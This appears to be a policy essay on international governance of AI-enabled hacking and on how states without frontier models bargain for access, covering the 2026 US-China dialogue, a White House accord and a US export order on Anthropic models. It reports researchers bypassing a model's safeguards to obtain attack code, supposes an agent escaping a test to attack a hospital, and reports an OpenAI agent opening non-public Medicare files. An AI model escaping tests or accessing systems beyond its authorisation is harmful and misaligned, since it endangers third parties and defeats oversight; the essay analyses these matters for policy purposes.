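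Tracing an attack to a country may not show that its government was responsible. Al Bayan's commentary points out that a state can blame independent hackers on its territory. The norm against knowingly allowing attacks from one's territory was meant to reduce this problem, because the victim needs to show only that the government knew about the attack and let it happen, but that knowledge is still hard to prove.

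Attribution deters an attack only if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker convincingly, L is the attacker's loss if that happens, and G is what it gains from the attack. With invented numbers, if the gain is 10 and the chance is 40%, the penalty must be worth more than 25. If AI halves the chance, the penalty must exceed 50. AI could have that effect, because two states that use the same open-weight model may leave similar code behind, and because the software can work at any hour. It could also help the investigators, who have more data to compare than they have people to read it.

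L has been the weak term for most of the internet's history. An article in the Center for European Policy Analysis's online journal argues that governments have had little reason to respect the norms because the penalties for hacking have been negligible for decades. It predicts that rules on AI will fail in the same way unless they include procedures for holding violators to account, and warns that China might sign an agreement without treating it as binding. The argument fits the events of 2015 to 2018 fairly well, since China seems to have been most careful while it faced the threat of sanctions.

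### AI declarations, institutes and UN bodies

At the first summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration. It listed cybersecurity as an area of particular concern, and the signatories promised to cooperate. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to state in advance which risks they would consider intolerable. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. Britain complained that the declaration did not deal adequately with national security. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 ended in another voluntary declaration.

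These texts have been useful mainly because they led to government bodies that test AI models. Britain announced its AI Security Institute, under an earlier name, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, founded a network of these bodies. They compare methods and run joint tests, including some on hacking by AI agents. China isn't a member. The British and American institutes could still assess the Chinese model Kimi K3, because testers don't need Beijing's permission to study a publicly available model. They cannot examine a model that a Chinese company or the Chinese army keeps to itself.

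The UN has two newer bodies for AI. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which reports each year on risks and opportunities but makes no binding recommendations. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The second is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. All member states can attend, and the chairs summarise the discussion instead of negotiating a text. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so neither covers a state's plans for offensive hacking.

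Smaller groups of allies have been more direct about the danger. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced models would transform cyberattacks within months rather than years. The alliance told organisations what to expect but placed no duty on the American companies that build such models. The G7's discussion of sharing models with trusted partners likewise concerns access to the models rather than limits on them.

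### The American and Chinese texts of 2026

The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed this a few days later. The two leaders agreed on its form during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results.

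The White House published the American list as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In its passage on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and agree to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two commitments but calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House claimed that both sides had adopted Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", but the Chinese list does not use it.

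The two lists match in substance, so there is little doubt about what the governments agreed. It is less clear how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), but neither list uses that wording. The Chinese list also records a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which might matter more if an AI system caused an accident between armed forces.

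When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reached an unwritten understanding on military AI. The American broadcaster VOA reported that no statement released after the talks mentioned it. The public account of its terms comes from Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who described them on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him in two versions. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and in the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

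The difference could matter for a ship whose defences may have to shoot down an incoming missile faster than a sailor can react. Firing automatically would break a rule about any decision, but probably not one about major operations. The case is harder when an army sends an AI agent into a foreign power company's network. An officer approved the operation, but the agent chooses which machines to attack, and perhaps nobody intended it to turn off the electricity.

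The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, but does not report any reference to armed forces. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) points out that Beijing gave no details or timetable for it.

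The United States and China made a better-documented commitment in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. Even a promise that can't be verified is more useful in writing, because each side can at least hold the other to the same words.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ found no information on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The written declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen committed their countries to a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to Global Times (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in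 ties*, 2026).

### The White House accord with six companies

The most detailed commitments about models that hack are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not an agreement between states. Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

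The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed. According to the accord, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

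The word "unintended" limits the promise, so a company that deliberately gave a government a model for attacking foreign networks would still comply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model. The companies therefore choose their own auditors, and two auditors could examine equally dangerous models and reach different conclusions.

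On 3 December the companies met administration officials and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies will also announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls by that day, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. They will coordinate through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

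A company that misses these dates faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine. Some in the industry and in Congress want stricter rules. Common Dreams (2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation under which the government could block models that fail independent safety tests. Two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. A law would also help American negotiators keep any promise they made on the companies' behalf.

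The table sets out who has promised what, who can check and what happens to a violator.

| Instrument | Parties | Obligation | Verifier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms of 2015 | All UN members | Do not damage critical infrastructure or knowingly host attacks; voluntary | None; states report on themselves | None; victims may impose sanctions |
| Wassenaar controls | 42 states, not China | License exports of tools for intrusion software | Each government, for its own exporters | National law, against exporters only |
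| Budapest Convention | About 80 states, not China or Russia | Outlaw hacking and share evidence; binding | Committee of the parties | National law, against criminals |
| UN cybercrime convention | States that ratify it | Similar duties, with wider sharing of evidence; binding once in force | Conference of the parties | National law, against criminals |
| Pall Mall code | More than 20 states | Regulate vendors of hacking tools; voluntary | None | None |
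| US-China agreement of 2015 | United States and China | No hacking to steal secrets for companies | Victims, security companies and intelligence agencies | None stated; the US threatened sanctions |
| AI summit declarations | Varies by summit | Cooperate on AI risks; voluntary | None | None |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, not China | Compare and develop tests; voluntary | The institutes test models but judge no state | None |
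| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discuss evidence on non-military AI | None | None |
| US-China dialogue and channel of 2026 | United States and China | Exchange views and communicate about incidents | None | None |
| Shenzhen understanding | United States and China | Keep humans involved in military decisions; unwritten | None | None |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Internal controls, audits and board review; voluntary | Auditors that the companies hire | None |

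### Why Washington and Beijing avoid binding limits

The American government objects to international control in principle. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, although he called for care.

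A second American reason for opposing limits is the race with China. Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use. On this view, a limit would weaken that defence. The argument is reasonable for patching software and stopping intruders, but it is less convincing against a rule that only requires each side to report accidents, since reporting takes nothing away from the leader.

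China is publicly more open to international rules, though not to the limits Washington would want. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should work together to prevent the misuse of AI rather than guard against each other, according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed exclusive groups and "technological monopolies" that hold back other countries, so it sees American chip controls as part of the problem. Two Chinese ministries had objected to the Commerce Department's new restrictions on remote access to chips, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

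Chinese state media and commentators also distrust the motive for the talks, claiming that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026). A limit that applied equally to both countries would still leave the United States with more chips, which gives China a reason to talk about cooperation but avoid numerical limits.

China and Russia proposed a code of conduct for cyberspace at the UN in 2011 and again in 2015, and Russia has called for a binding treaty. The United States and its allies replied that existing law was enough, that nobody could verify compliance with a treaty, and that the proposals would help governments control what their citizens read. A state's support for binding rules seems to depend a good deal on whose conduct they would restrict.

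### Starting with incident reporting

A duty to report incidents is less demanding for either government than a limit, because neither side has to slow down, admit inspectors or reveal a model's weights. Such duties also have precedents in other fields. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A year later they agreed on rules for encounters between their warships, and officers from both sides met regularly to review the year's incidents. Both agreements stayed in force during periods when arms control talks had stopped.

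An AI agent could escape from a test in California and attack a hospital in Shanghai. The hospital's engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and might assume that the US government had ordered it. The US could use the channel to identify the servers, confirm that no official had authorised the attack, and say whether the agent was still running. The hospital could then block the right addresses, and Beijing would have less reason to retaliate.

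The victim can check part of such a report against its own logs. This makes reporting easier to verify than a promise about training, where the party making the promise holds all the evidence. This check works only for incidents the victim notices, but a developer that stayed silent would risk being found out later.

The September texts do not define an incident, and much depends on that definition. An agent escaping into a foreign network would clearly count. It is less clear whether the term covers a model that breaks out of its test but reaches only computers in its own country, or a discovery that weakens encryption. The White House has said that recent findings by AI companies about encryption do not present "an immediate and widespread threat". China uses some of the same encryption and might prefer to assess the threat itself.

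The channel would also need to carry a first warning within hours and a fuller account later. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the EU's AI Act has its own reporting duty. China requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over the AI Security Institute's hardest test network in less than a day, so a report that arrived after 15 days would be too late to be much use to defenders.

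Reports could themselves be dangerous, because if an escaped agent used an unknown flaw, a full description would give the other government an exploit. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly found flaws to the authorities within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that state hackers benefit from this. The first warning could leave out the flaw and give only the network addresses and signs of the intrusion, while the AI developer told the software's maker about the flaw privately. The victim and everyone else using the software would remain exposed until the maker issued a patch.

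The value of a channel also depends on whether the other side answers and tells the truth. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a line to Moscow set up for cyber incidents to warn Russia about interfering in the American election, but Russia denied any involvement.

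No government will report an attack it ordered. At most, it will call the attack an accident, which will sometimes be true of attacks by AI agents. Other states are more likely to believe that explanation if earlier reports have proved accurate, so governments have good reason to start by reporting minor incidents, before they need the channel for a serious one.

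## Why states without frontier models have little bargaining power

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 connects only those two governments, though an escaped AI agent could attack a network anywhere. Other states have no frontier AI developer of their own, so they have to ask a foreign company or its government for access, warnings and restraint. Some of them, such as Britain, Japan and Australia, are middle powers with large economies or diplomatic weight.

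Leverage is a state's ability to change another party's conduct by offering or withholding something that party wants. An outside option is what a party gets if the talks fail. The argument that these states have little bargaining power has four steps:

1. They need access to frontier models to defend their own systems.
2. Only a few suppliers exist.
3. The supplier's government can revoke access.
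4. They have little to withhold that would change that government's decision.

A model of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 helps connect these steps. In a simple version, two parties divide a total gain V, and each receives its outside option plus half of whatever the deal adds:

state's share = d + ½ × (V − d − e)

where d is the state's outside option and e is the supplier's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 20, the supplier could get 9 by selling elsewhere, and the state could get 2 from an older model. The deal adds 9, so the state ends up with 6.5. If a better alternative raises the state's outside option to 8, the deal adds only 3, but the state's share rises to 9.5. The state does better without threatening anyone, because it needs the deal less.

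If the supplier's government thinks that sharing the model would do more harm than good, V can fall below d + e. The two sides then have no gain to divide, so skilful negotiation over the terms won't help.

### How much defenders need the newest model

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes AI code analysis as a game-changer for defenders if they have reliable access to it. Anthropic says the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June.

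A state without access to frontier models still gets much of their defensive benefit. When Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, they protect everyone who installs the update. The state is worse off with software that only it uses, such as a tax system or a national power company's controls, because no foreign vendor will examine that software. It also can't measure for itself what attackers with such a model could do to its banks and ministries.

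Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching software flaws rather than finding them. A government that takes months to install updates would therefore gain little from a longer list of flaws. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues on similar grounds that governments should spend more on patching and resilient systems and less on restricting models.

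How far the first step holds therefore depends on which models the attackers have. A defender whose model is six months old is in little danger if attackers have nothing better, but in much more danger if they have stolen the latest one.

### Where the chips and developers are

Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI compute of the United States, according to *Access is Not Safety*, an Uppsala University essay by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey. They expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030 on current plans. Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers found that about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. These shares are approximate because the dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total. They also reflect location rather than ownership, and an American company may own a data centre in Europe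 or the Gulf.

Frontier developers are even more concentrated. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which all signed the White House accord, are American. Their main challengers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company decides who gets its models.

A foreign buyer of the best closed models ultimately depends on one government, because a single order from Washington could cover all the American developers. Competition among those developers therefore gives the buyer less bargaining power than it normally would.

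Being able to use Chinese open-weight models instead of American ones improves the bargaining position of states without frontier models. The AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The Stimson Center expects that fear of losing American models may push countries towards Chinese ones. Nobody can revoke a model that a state has already downloaded and runs on its own chips, but the state would still depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing newer ones.

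### The order of 12 June

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The countries include Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times source cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the enlarged programme also includes NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

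Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that ENISA and NATO gained access to Mythos 5 on that day, which is too early in ENISA's case. Anthropic had offered ENISA access after meeting the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, but an ENISA official said the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, Pisonero Hernández said in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Mythos 5 was not released until 9 June. The order that followed therefore took away access that ENISA expected to have and did not interrupt any testing.

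Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick. The department uses such letters to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

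Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating an attack.

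Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws without any such trick, but it still complied. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, including Americans.

Some accounts date the shutdown to 13 June. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute. His log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) shows the last reply at 9:57 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, when it was already 13 June in Europe, and the first failure about a minute later. He lost access about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

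The sources also differ by a day on when the order ended. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give 1 July. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the controls on 30 June and the company restored access the next day. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) also dates the revocation to 30 June.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
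|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| Night of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Listed American organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations |

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and researchers had built Fable 5 into their work. The practical loss was smaller than the alarm suggested, because they had been able to use the model for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. A similar order against models that a health service had relied on for a year would do far more damage.

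The case strongly supports the third step of the argument, because one department ended foreign access in a single evening. OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. Later that month, it limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request.

The order's legality is less clear. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export control law because it covered merely using a model. Customers only use these models remotely, so some export specialists doubted that anything was being exported. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. No court settled whether the order was lawful before it ended.

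### What the allies tried

Britain spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption. It had a better claim than most countries, since its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of Britain getting one.

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six were "quite annoyed and upset" by the different treatment of foreign users. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis because so many institutions relied on one provider.

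At the summit's opening dinner, several delegates spoke to American officials, mainly Lutnick, about letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the models despite the ban. Diplomats said in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) that the partners could be countries or companies. They would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls the proposal a compromise, because Washington did not want to open the models to everyone but could not shut out its allies completely.

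The idea would have addressed one of Washington's stated concerns, that Chinese or Russian intelligence might get hold of the model. An ally could have offered to vet its users, secure its computers and report suspicious activity. But the scheme would also have made the division between allies permanent. Countries outside it would have lacked the insiders' tools while facing attackers who might have comparable models.

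French president Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if the supply could stop at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the leaders that access was in both sides' interest because their financial systems were connected (The National, 2026). An attack on a European bank could spread losses to American ones.

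The summit ended with a promise of closer coordination and a study of frontier AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. Nine days later, Lutnick wrote a letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*), but all of them were American (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

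### Why Washington lifted the order

White House AI adviser David Sacks had written early on that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem so that the government could lift the control and Fable could return, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards.

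In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed further conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these conditions or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

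American companies were also pressing for a reversal. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders at firms including Nvidia and Adobe signed an open letter saying the ban made it harder to find and fix flaws. They added that China's Kimi 2.7 remained freely available. Anthropic met Commerce officials on the Monday after the order and spoke with them daily until the partial release.

The allies' actions had no obvious effect. Washington refused Britain's request, gave the first exemption to Americans only, and negotiated the final terms with the company. When it lifted the order, Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Mythos 5, the version defenders most wanted, remained limited to approved American organisations. If allied pressure had been decisive, the allies would probably have got Mythos 5 too.

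In Nash's model, Washington had decided in June that V was too low for a deal. The new safeguards and Anthropic's promises raised V by making foreign access look less risky, while the allies' complaints did not reduce the risk.

They may still have had a small influence. The US government wants other countries to adopt what it calls the American AI stack: American chips, cloud services and models. Kerry (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, warns that frustration with the United States and growing ambitions to develop AI domestically could hinder that goal. Officials may have been thinking of lost sales when they decided to end the ban for everyone, but none of the published letters mentions this, so there is no direct evidence for it.

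A threat to stop buying works only if the other side believes it and expects to lose more from the lost sales than from conceding. Each ally's threat was weak on both counts. A country that gave up American models would harm its own companies first, and the US government could expect it to come back when the next model appeared. The lost sales would also hurt American AI companies, while it was the government that feared a leak to China.

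A few states control something the United States cannot easily replace, such as ASML's chipmaking machines in the Netherlands and TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Neither state used these as a threat in June, and both rely on American military protection, which gives Washington a much stronger threat. The fourth step therefore holds for most states acting alone, but not necessarily for all.

### What non-nuclear states had to sell in the 1960s

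Non-nuclear states had more bargaining power when the superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany, Sweden, Italy, Japan and India had the industry and scientists to build a bomb, or could expect to have them soon, so their promises not to build one were valuable. The Soviet Union particularly wanted that promise from West Germany.

The states without nuclear weapons won better terms during the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented a draft that would have lasted indefinitely, left the article on inspections blank and mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. The treaty that opened for signature in July 1968 had a binding article on disarmament negotiations and an initial term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. After West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would burden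 only their nuclear industries, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to let international inspectors into American civilian plants as well.

States that might refuse to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could change its text, but the concession they won was not very large, since the disarmament article has no deadline. India found it too small and stayed out, then tested a nuclear device in 1974.

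A state that lacks the compute to train a frontier model cannot win concessions by promising not to train one. If Portugal made that promise, neither the United States nor China would gain anything, because both already expected Portugal not to train one.

The comparison has limits. Many countries that joined the nuclear treaty could not have built a bomb either, but they benefited from terms that more capable states had won, because the text was the same for all non-nuclear members. An access deal for selected partners doesn't spread benefits this way.

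States without frontier models can also make other promises that the United States values. They can refuse to let Chinese developers rent advanced chips in their data centres, or help to stop chip smuggling. Malaysia could bargain with such a promise more easily than Portugal, because Chinese companies already use data centres in Southeast Asia. These promises are a real source of leverage, but a country with few chips has little to offer.

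### The Australian Medicare files

In June 2026, the month of the export order, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Australia is one of America's closest allies and a fellow member of the Five Eyes, but its government was not told until 10 September, at least 72 days later.

Once Canberra knew, it had several possible remedies, none of them strong:

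- **Criminal law.** Australia outlaws unauthorised access to restricted data, but prosecutors have to prove that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. When an agent acts in a way that nobody ordered, there may be no such person.
- **Privacy law.** The Australian regulator can investigate a foreign company that does business in the country, if the files contained personal information. The most useful evidence, the agent's own records, would be on the company's servers.
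- **International law.** Australia could claim against the United States only if it could link the conduct to the American government. A private company's accident usually does not qualify. The UN norm on attacks from a state's territory would help only if Washington had known of this one.
- **Purchasing.** The government could stop buying from OpenAI, but it would also lose the company's help in defending its networks.

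It could also protest to Washington and ask for an investigation. All these responses depend on someone telling the victim, and the delay made each one harder because organisations often delete network logs after a few months. California's rule on reporting serious incidents would not have helped, because it requires developers to tell California's authorities, not foreign governments.

The Australian case extends the argument about access, because a state can be harmed by a frontier model even if it never uses one. Declining to buy therefore does not protect it, and its alternative to an agreement on safety is to keep bearing the risk.

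### How access widened by September

Access spread after the order ended. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and more than three months after the offer. ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, Newman reported, and it got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

These are real gains for an institution that had no frontier model to test in April, and they count against any claim that outsiders can get nothing. It is harder to say what produced them. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that thirty members of the European Parliament had called for ENISA to get access, and that Anthropic had declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing. The Commission has not said whether this pressure led to the agreement.

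The Commission's new powers under the AI Act, which began on 2 August, were probably more important than the letters. The Commission can now demand access to a model and compel its developer to reduce risks. Anthropic made its offer in May, before those powers took effect, but it knew they were coming. OpenAI handed over Astra soon after they took effect. This timing is consistent with the powers having mattered more than the letters, but it doesn't prove that they did.

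Competition also gave the companies a reason to offer access, since a company that refused while its rival agreed would look unhelpful to regulators and customers. OpenAI wrote to the Commission in May to offer its own model while Anthropic was still negotiating. George Osborne, a former British finance minister and OpenAI's lead executive in the talks, said the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions and utilities, according to IAPP.

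Anthropic also wanted more defenders to have these tools. It said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need them, and that it planned further expansion abroad. The delay arose partly because Europe had to set up a secure way to use the model, and partly because of American restrictions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that these restrictions complicated the talks and left foreign institutions' access uncertain even after Washington eased them.

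States without frontier models therefore had some leverage over companies that wanted their business and had to obey their laws, but much less over the government that could overrule those companies.

### Whether access gives a say over training or release

ENISA's access is limited to defensive use and excludes the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing, though different safeguards could change the results. It is also unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem, since Anthropic had finished training the model and customers were already using it when the agency gained access.

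A state that has tested one frontier model may not get to test the next. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the original Mythos in April but did not get to test Mythos 5.1. Britain had skilled testers and a good working relationship with Anthropic, but it had no right to test the new model. A British government source told the Financial Times that officials feared this was a sign of what was to come, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026).

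As part of the settlement in June, Anthropic promised designated American agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with the testers, and a large allocation of compute for their research. The announcement included no similar promises to allied governments.

Testing a model before release can influence its developer even without legal force, because a damaging result may persuade the developer to delay the launch or add safeguards. Testing after release can still lead to repairs, as Amazon's report did, but that report had so much effect because the Commerce Department acted on it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that safety also depends on decisions during training, such as which behaviour to reward, and on the pace of development. A foreign agency that receives a finished model can tell its hospitals and banks what to prepare for, but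 the developer has already made those decisions.

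## How states without frontier models might gain influence

The European Union's cybersecurity agency can now test Mythos 5, but it had no part in deciding how Anthropic trained the model or when to release it. Proposals to give outsiders more influence often mix three aims. The first is access to frontier models, which a country could use, for example, to find flaws in its own systems. The second is protection, which means suffering less harm from such models, including those the country never uses. The third is a say over development, which means the power to change what a company trains, how it tests the model or when it releases it.

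A state can achieve one aim without achieving the others. For example, even if Australia had been OpenAI's best customer, the company's agent could still have opened the Medicare files.

### Siding with Washington or Beijing

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes two strategies for middle powers, aligning with a superpower and coordinating with one another. A state that aligns can offer American or Chinese companies energy, public data or preferential treatment. It can also promise the superpower's government that it will keep advanced chips away from the rival superpower. In return, it hopes to get access to the best models and help building data centres.

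Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that middle powers should import American frontier systems. Chatham House accepts part of this argument because the next leap in cyber capability is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China.

The United Arab Emirates has gained access to American AI by aligning itself with the United States. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The country has also arranged nationwide access to OpenAI's chatbot. The US government would find it harder to take back chips in a local data centre than to close an account on an American server. But a public chatbot is very different from a cyber model with its filters off. Chatham House also sees only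 a weak link between building AI infrastructure and defending networks.

The June 2026 suspension is the best evidence against relying on alignment with a state that has frontier models, because it cut off close allies along with everyone else. A government that still chooses to align could at least ask for a notice period before any future cut-off.

A state would gain less access to models by aligning with China than with the United States, because Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their best models. China could still offer chips, data centres and closed models, but a state that accepted them might lose access to American ones.

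### Bargaining as a bloc

Chatham House prefers coordination, and suggests that countries acting as a group could appeal to two interests they share with the AI companies, trust and stability. The companies want customers to trust them, and neither side wants a failure that spreads through the whole financial or health system.

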